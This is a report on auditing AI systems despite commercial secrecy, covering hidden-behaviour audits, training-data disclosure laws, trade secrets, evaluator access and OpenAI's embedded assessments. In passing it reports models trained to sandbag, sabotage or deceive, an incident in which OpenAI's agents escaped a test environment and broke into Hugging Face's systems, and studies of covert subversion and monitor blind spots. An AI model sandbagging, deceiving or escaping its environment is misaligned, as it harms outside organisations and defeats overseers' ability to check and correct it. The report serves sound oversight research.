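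The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools for inspecting the target model's internals helped less. A stronger investigator would probably do better.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time when a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. When a model had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the tool gave almost no advantage over talking to the model. An outsider who doesn't know how a maker trained its model can't tell which of these results to expect, so a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

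Behaviours that appear only in narrow circumstances can be even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to favour a particular party under a certain condition. Auditors who didn't know which party the models favoured never detected this favouritism with any of five techniques that used only the models' outputs, even if they knew the condition.

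Human auditors can struggle too, even with access to a model's internals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly flagged all three normal models. It classified two correctly when it was allowed to train the models further. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two and a half right on average. The people who built the models were trying to fool the team, so accidental flaws might be easier to find.

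Audits work better when a model doesn't try to hide what it does. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who read the most suspicious ones classified all five models correctly. In its own summary, the AI auditor pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but those flags got lost among thousands of results.

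Outputs can also reveal much about some ordinary effects of training. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to list the topics that a model refuses to discuss. Their program repeatedly got the model to name sensitive subjects and tested each one. For one model, the program found 83% of the 36 topics that the model's training data covered, and simply asking the model found 77%. They could calculate these percentages only because the model's maker had published the data. For a commercial model, the same program would produce a list, but nobody outside the company could tell how much was missing.

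Contamination and copying are even harder for a second AI system to judge, because it has no record of the first one's training data. It could report whether it recognises a test question, but both models may have memorised the question from the same public text, and their agreement on the answer would then look like confirmation. Membership inference needs reference models known not to have trained on the text. Another company's model is a poor choice, because it may have trained on that text too. Asking the first model about its training doesn't help much either, since a model has no list of its sources and may generate a plausible but false answer.

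### What the law makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, covers the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is broad in scope and not technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and makers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce the duty from August 2026.

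California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics that developers must cover in their summaries, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law applies to systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. It sets no penalty, but California could probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

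Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025 to block the law. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". It claims that the law is too vague, compels it to speak, and would take its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal the datasets. It has also argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

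A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court let the company continue its case but found its property claim too abstract. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend it while the case continues, so a ruling for either side would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

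The summaries published so far are very general. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. OpenAI reports that it began collecting data around 2018. xAI, which published a summary despite its lawsuit, also lists broad groups such as public internet data.

Neither law requires a searchable list of individual works, which someone would need to look up a test question, a copied paragraph or a rare medical case. The collection dates in a Californian summary could sometimes help, because data that a developer finished collecting before a test existed can't include that test. A start date alone can't rule a test out, and a description such as "public internet data" could cover almost any published test.

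More detailed summaries would help, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't make the most advanced systems trustworthy, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine those details in private and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do with a company's accounts.

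## What commercial secrecy withholds from an auditor

An auditor normally has to ask a company for access to its training data, and the company can normally refuse. The same is true of model weights, internal documents such as test results and incident reports, and often reasoning records, the text that many models write while working towards an answer.

### Why companies keep things back

Anyone with a copy of a leading model's weights could run it without paying the extremely high cost of training it. They could also train it further to remove its safeguards, so companies guard weights for security as well as profit. Training data can show rivals how to build a similar model, and both training data and logs of users' conversations may contain personal information. Brundage and colleagues note that companies also withhold details of how a model might help someone make biological or chemical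 weapons, because those details could themselves be misused. A company may also want to hide something merely because it is embarrassing or could lead to a lawsuit.

A rival can ask a model many ordinary questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, which is known as distillation. Reasoning records make distillation easier because they show the steps as well as the answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full records from users.

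Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used queries to extract training data or reverse-engineer parts of a model. In one example from 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on queries and recovered a complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then restricted some features of their query services. Such restrictions can also hamper honest auditors, because several of the methods described earlier require the probability a model assigns to each word.

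### How trade-secret law works

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner doesn't have to register it, and legal protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. A patent usually lasts 20 years and requires the owner to publish the invention.

Trade-secret law forbids people to obtain a secret by theft or by breaking a promise of confidentiality. In the US and the EU, it generally lets them discover the same information independently or work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully, although a contract may forbid such study. Someone who tests a public chatbot is therefore not usually stealing a trade secret, but the law gives them no right to see anything more.

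Courts and regulators can sometimes override this protection. A judge can order a company to produce a secret as evidence and let only the other side's lawyers and experts see it. A regulator with the necessary powers can inspect a secret and keep it confidential, so the secret stays protected. US law also protects employees who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government, even if the report contains a trade secret.

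### Two cases from before chatbots

In 2013, police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The report rated Loomis as high risk. The program's maker, Northpointe, treated its calculation as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how it weighed the information about him.

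Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016), partly because he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, on which the score was based. Checking these could reveal a mistake such as an extra arrest, but not whether the program gave arrests too much weight. The court did rule that a score must not decide a sentence and that future reports must warn judges about the program's limits, including its secrecy.

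Outsiders could still measure how often COMPAS was wrong. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for more than 7,000 people in a Florida county and looked up whether police had arrested them again. Of those who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe disputed the analysis, but the two sides could debate it without the formula being public.

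A hospital made a similar check on a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large maker of medical-records software, supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. Epic had reported that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would get a higher risk score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a figure of 63%, based on 38,455 hospital stays.

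At the alert setting studied, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the 2,552 hospital stays in which patients developed sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it. The researchers could test the model without Epic's development records because the hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' outcomes. Most chatbot users have no such record of how the chatbot's answers turned out.

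### What auditors usually get

In their January 2026 review, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of leading AI systems had only black-box access, often the same access as ordinary users. Developers decided whether to give them more. Evaluators could seldom test a model more than a few weeks before its release, and they rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documents about training.

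Government institutes in the US and UK, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, had more access than most evaluators and tested models in greater depth. Some saw records of a model's reasoning or versions of the model with fewer safeguards, but companies often provided a fixed set of reasoning examples instead of the reasoning behind every answer. Several evaluators have since negotiated deeper access.

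Black-box testing can also be difficult in practice. Brundage and colleagues describe companies limiting queries so severely that tests became impractical, or updating a model halfway through an evaluation. Sometimes a company substituted a weaker version when its computers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Companies also often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the evaluators' questions, and such training could contaminate later tests.

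In an interview with Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argued that auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo, who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, compared giving an auditor a million documents to giving them nothing. For example, an auditor with only the files might never find out which of two conflicting test results the company relied on, but an engineer could tell them.

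### When queries can replace access

How much an auditor loses by not seeing inside a model depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues measured this with simulated auditors, varying how much of a model they could see, how many queries they could use and how much computing power they had. Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task, and its number of adjustable weights represented its computing power.

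At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's final output. The next level added the numerical score or word probabilities behind that output. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times on three tasks.

- **Estimating unfairness.** This task involved the 1,650 small classifiers described earlier, which made yes-or-no decisions about members of two groups. The probe used 4 to 100 queries to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between the shares of each group that received a "yes".
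- **Detecting falsified responses.** They trained another 1,500 classifiers. The probe had to tell whether a reported response was the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input.
- **Detecting lies.** They used four language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer that it would otherwise have got right. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

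The table shows how much each resource helped. The percentages for falsified responses and lies use the same measure as the sepsis study, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Task | Seeing more of the model | More queries | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating unfairness | Reduced the error by 1–3 percentage points | Reduced it by 4–10 points with larger probes | Reduced it by 2–10 points |
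| Detecting falsified responses | Raised the average score from 50% to about 69% | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Detecting lies | The first hidden layer added 13 points, and each further layer 1 point or less | Added 17 points without hidden layers and 6 with them | Added at most 3.5 points |

Queries matter most for the fairness gap because it is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and the main difficulty is getting enough of them. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 50% of another. If an auditor tests 50 applications from each group, the estimated gap will typically be off by about eight points due to chance. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error is less than one point.

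More queries don't help in the same way if the answers are false. If an auditor sends the lender an application that its model would reject, the lender can secretly run a similar application that the model approves and report that result instead. "Approved" is a normal answer, and it doesn't show which application produced it. Probes based only on the yes or no therefore did no better than guessing, however many queries they used.

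Hidden layers help because they retain traces of the application that the model actually processed. The layer nearest the input added about five points even when the probe already had the later ones, perhaps because the later layers had lost some of those traces. A lender could falsify the hidden layers too, but Goyal and colleagues point out that faking many layers of calculation is harder than changing a "no" to a "yes". The auditor would still need a good enough probe and enough examples to notice inconsistencies.

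In lie detection, extra transcripts almost made up for missing access. Probes scored 90% with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 92% with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 98% with 3,000 transcripts and access to one. But from the text of the replies alone, probes scored 91% on Google's model and 78% on Mistral's, so an auditor who had tested only Google's might badly underestimate how much access Mistral's required.

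The lie detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most data and access, they scored 99% on the kind they had trained on but averaged 67% on others. In one of the new tests, models under pressure chose a different answer from their usual one. On this test, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts did no better than guessing for Meta's model (49%) and Mistral's (47%). On average, extra training examples made probes with hidden layers slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, possibly because they learned details specific to the original kind.

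Results like these could help companies and auditors negotiate. If a company refuses to reveal hidden layers, an auditor measuring unfair treatment could accept more queries instead and lose little. An auditor who suspects falsified answers should refuse that exchange. Diakopoulos similarly argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that access should match the purpose of the audit. For instance, access to the weights helps an auditor check whether further training would weaken a model's safeguards.

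The exact exchange rates probably won't carry over to commercial systems. The classifiers were tiny and used artificial data with only five inputs. The language models were far larger, but the researchers tested them on only one task, using existing transcripts. The researchers also knew which responses were false and used that to train the probes, whereas a real auditor would first have to find reliable examples. Some comparisons use the best of the 64 runs, which makes the probes look better than a typical attempt, but a better method might get more from the same access. The experiment also didn't vary access to training data or internal documents, so it didn't measure how much those would help.

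### What was missing from X's published code

The social network X has voluntarily published much of the code that selects posts for its users, so we can see where an outside reader gets stuck. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision backwards from the finished timeline until they found its source or reached something X hadn't published. They found 13 of these dead ends in code that the published system uses.

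Suppose the system is determining whether to show a paying subscriber's reply to someone who doesn't follow the subscriber. The code rejects any reply more than 48 hours old, and an outsider can check this rule completely. The code then sends the reply to a ranking model, which predicts how likely the viewer is to respond in each of 15 ways, such as liking it, but outsiders don't have this model.

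The next step multiplies these predictions by weights and adds the results. The published code contains the formula, but all 30 possible weights are set to zero, and X keeps the real values elsewhere. A reader can see that the system combines likes with other responses, but not which of these it rewards. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the writer, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. Both figures are defaults that X may have changed.

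The effect of paying for a subscription has also become harder to check. Code from 2023 multiplied the scores of subscribers with a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies those boosts, but the ranking model still receives data on whether the writer has a checkmark. Without the model, nobody outside X can tell how much the checkmark affects ranking.

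X's language model, Grok, can also label posts as spam, as low quality or by political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the political label doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, but they couldn't check whether unpublished parts of the system use the label for something else. Even if X published Grok's weights and instructions, an auditor would still need the labels X had stored, because the model might label the same post differently the next time.

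Some of the omissions may well be justified. If X published its exact rules for detecting spam, spammers could adjust their posts to avoid them, and if it published its ranking weights, competitors could copy them. But an outsider who doesn't know what is missing can't tell whether a particular omission is justified or only protects X from criticism.

Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in old parts of X's published code that the current system never runs. They could easily have mistaken these for further dead ends. They also could not confirm that X runs the code it published, and they did not study the rewritten version that X released separately in January 2026.

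### When courts and regulators can demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which lets it demand to see some of what an outside reader cannot. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce risks. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine.

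*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lists the kinds of access to a model that the European Commission can request, including source code, weights and any level of access that the company gives its employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn what they are testing. The list doesn't name training data, but it is open-ended, and the Commission can request information about the data separately.

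The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they see confidential, and the rules restrict the disclosure of business secrets during enforcement proceedings. The public may learn the Commission's conclusion without seeing all the evidence, but somebody independent of the company will have examined it.

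The European Commission has started with less intrusive methods. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes discussions with companies as its first choice, with formal powers available if those aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The answers can reveal a lot, but the company writes them, so they are no substitute for examining the model.

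Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that some requests followed incidents in which the two companies' AI agents gained access to other organisations' systems. The Commission had reportedly found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

EU law also gives individuals some rights. In Austria, a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) as case C-203/22. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports the court's ruling that people in this position are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision.

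To comply with the ruling, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used, but it doesn't have to publish its algorithm. A complicated formula alone wouldn't be enough. A useful explanation might tell the customer how much a higher income would have changed the result. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. Loomis had no comparable way to get the COMPAS calculation examined. But companies only owe these explanations for automated decisions about a person, so the ruling wouldn't help someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave them bad medical advice.

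California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on publication. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new model. The reports must describe the role of any outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require companies to use them. Companies can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow, and keep the full version for five years.

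SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it defines them narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that the definition didn't cover an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law gives outside auditors no right to investigate such an incident, so they still need the company's permission to see its internal records.

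## Who sets the terms of an outside audit

A company usually agrees terms with outside auditors before letting them in. The terms cover who does the audit, who pays, which questions are in scope, how long the auditors have, what they can see and how much they can publish. Any of these can decide what an audit finds. Auditors who can read only one week's records will miss whatever happened the week before. If they find a problem but can't publish the evidence, readers have to trust the auditors' account.

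In September 2026, two AI companies promised unusually generous terms. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged to let outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise on 12 September.

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge, as described there, does not specify the other terms, including whether the company picks its own auditor. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's later programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of what Altman promised.

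### An investigation with a narrow scope

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which had the right to redact their report. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators took no payment, and OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning.

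Under the agreement, the investigators could examine only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next model would probably care more about the excluded topics than about those the investigators could examine.

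OpenAI also set the dates, defining the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from that week. In a conference presentation, OpenAI described related activity going back to May and a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The investigators therefore couldn't have used their transcripts to work out when the trouble began.

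OpenAI also wrote its own report, partly informed by the investigation. The investigators didn't see it before publication, and their agreement didn't cover checking its claims. Readers who knew that outsiders were involved could easily have assumed that the investigators endorsed the report.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks OpenAI's cooperation set an excellent precedent. There is a good case for this view, because companies had often given outside evaluators only a fixed set of reasoning examples, or none.

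Others thought outsiders needed much more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. It argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because some of the most severe risks may come from models a company uses only internally, and because safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument.

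Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators, and later one of three safety employees the company fired. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Korbak says that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors can see what employees see, and not if the company brings them in for one defined task. He was criticising a later programme, but the August investigation was also a single defined task. Its scope suited finding out what the agents had done that week. To judge whether OpenAI could prevent a similar incident, the investigators would have needed to follow the evidence into its security records and monitoring systems, and back through the preceding months.

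### Choosing and paying the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) worry that this could make the evaluators less independent. A company could pick an evaluator that is lenient or lacks the expertise to find many problems. Neither company has obviously done so, and METR, which both have chosen, has a long record of testing advanced models.

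Not all outside auditors are paid by the company they audit. METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI for the August investigation, in line with their usual policy. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Companies could, for example, pay into a common fund whose managers chose the auditors, so that an auditor would not lose a customer by criticising a company.

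Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator holds no equity in the company it evaluates and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. A fee doesn't always create dependence. One contract makes little difference to a firm as large as Accenture, but the same money might pay half the staff of a small non-profit.

An unpaid evaluator can depend on a company in other ways. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is now assessing OpenAI's safety tests on terms described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace, approves the individual Transluce staff members and decides whether they get more access than first agreed. The two organisations also plan a larger assessment in early 2027, and the hope of being invited back gives an evaluator some reason to be tactful.

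Companies also pay their financial auditors, and this has sometimes gone badly wrong. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. US law now makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. It also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and requires the lead partner to hand over after five years. The same law created a body to inspect auditors' work.

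The company still pays under this system, but it can't skip the audit or write its own rules for one. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to negotiate the rules of their embedded evaluations. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet.

### Who controls the report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

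An evaluator working inside a company also learns things that never go into a report, and the companies feared that evaluators would take this knowledge to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

These measures might prevent leaks, but they could also weaken the audits. An engineer may be less frank about a failed test when a colleague is listening, and a company that watches its auditors learns what they are looking for. METR has begun work at Anthropic and is also one of OpenAI's assessors, so a ban on working at two companies would require it to use separate teams if the ban applied only to individuals, or to choose one company if it applied to whole organisations.

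A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring system misses 30% of planted attacks because it never reads a certain kind of message. The company has good reason to keep the explanation secret, since an attacker could use it. But without the explanation, outside experts can't tell whether the fault is easy to fix. If the company also removes the 30% figure, readers of the report learn only that the monitoring system has weaknesses, which is probably true of every such system.

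The companies' positions changed during the talks. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays that until at least 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

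OpenAI's position is consistent with its promise as long as it removes only genuine secrets. Anthropic's rule for new firms is harder to reconcile with what Amodei said, because the right to approve a report is a form of editorial control, even if Anthropic uses it only to correct misunderstandings. New firms may also be the least willing to object, since they probably want to build a relationship with the company.

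*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software makers this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. A delay is harder to justify when assessors find that one of the company's public safety claims is false, because people may be relying on the claim in the meantime.

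Some unwelcome findings have become public even though companies control publication. In November, METR published a report about how Anthropic was using AI to develop new models faster. NPR says the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people called for new regulation. METR had worked with Anthropic before, so it was presumably among the evaluators that already had broad freedom in their work.

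### Four sets of terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed the company's first embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. Their tasks and terms differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, relevant training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
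| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of training, tests and monitoring | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
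| Goodfire | Problems during training, studied through models' internals | Models' internal computations | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its six-person team working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

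Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well help make OpenAI's models safer, but mainly advising OpenAI's researchers is a different job from reporting to the public on whether OpenAI's claims are true.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff can ask to see more, and they will report publicly what they requested and what OpenAI refused. They can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so someone outside OpenAI's management will be able to see what the company removed.

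Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because the Hugging Face incident mainly involved an internal model, and METR and Redwood were able to publish their findings about it. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

According to NPR, Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list, so that employee can't simply tell the team about a problem.

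Even when a conversation takes place, Apollo can't publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system stopped working for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the failure. If the logs are unclear and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the failure. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken rumours, but it also lets the company keep out of the report evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

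Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might have found problems that nobody thought to mention. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

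### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which draws on auditing in other industries, proposes that evaluators should try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Its pilot at OpenAI follows this design. The team will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the people or safeguards controlling it:

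1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Confirming a claim like the third takes much more access than disproving it. A single clear attempt at subversion would disprove it, wherever Apollo found the evidence. To confirm it, Apollo would need records covering most of the models' internal use, and some assurance that OpenAI hadn't left any out.

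In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Faisal (2026) quotes both in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

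The two statements may conflict less than they seem to, because Chen was describing the initial access, which OpenAI might have planned to widen later, while Meinke was describing the full scope. But even for the first stage, OpenAI had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with access to one part of one model's training. The wording also left OpenAI to decide which models to select and which training data was "relevant", so a disagreement like this was always likely.

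Nightingale sided with Apollo, arguing in a memo quoted by Faisal that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". This seems right if Meinke's description is accurate. Records from one part of one model's training could show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not how models behaved during internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already described the terms as falling short of what it thinks a credible evaluation of this kind requires.

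The dispute also affects the argument about regulation. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and has offered outside organisations such as Apollo instead. That alternative is much less convincing if the company can narrow an assessment after announcing it.

Financial auditors have more leverage when a company withholds records. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and US regulators generally won't accept a listed company's accounts with such a report, so the company has a strong reason to hand the records over. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including any questions it couldn't assess. But OpenAI could presumably keep training and releasing models even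 if Apollo reported that it couldn't reach a conclusion, so Apollo has little leverage beyond publicity.

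## Auditing a system without disclosing its data or weights

Companies often refuse access because their secrets could leak. That objection is weaker if an outsider can confirm a claim without taking the secrets away, or without seeing them at all. For example, a regulator might want to confirm that a chatbot scored 90% on a medical test, or that its training data contained none of a certain author's books, without the company handing over its files.

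### Fingerprints and proofs

Many of these methods start with a commitment, in which the company runs its file of weights through a hash function and publishes the result. A hash function is a standard formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string, so the company can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. If a record is predictable, such as a date of birth, the company needs to add a secret random number before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could hash every possible date and look for a match.

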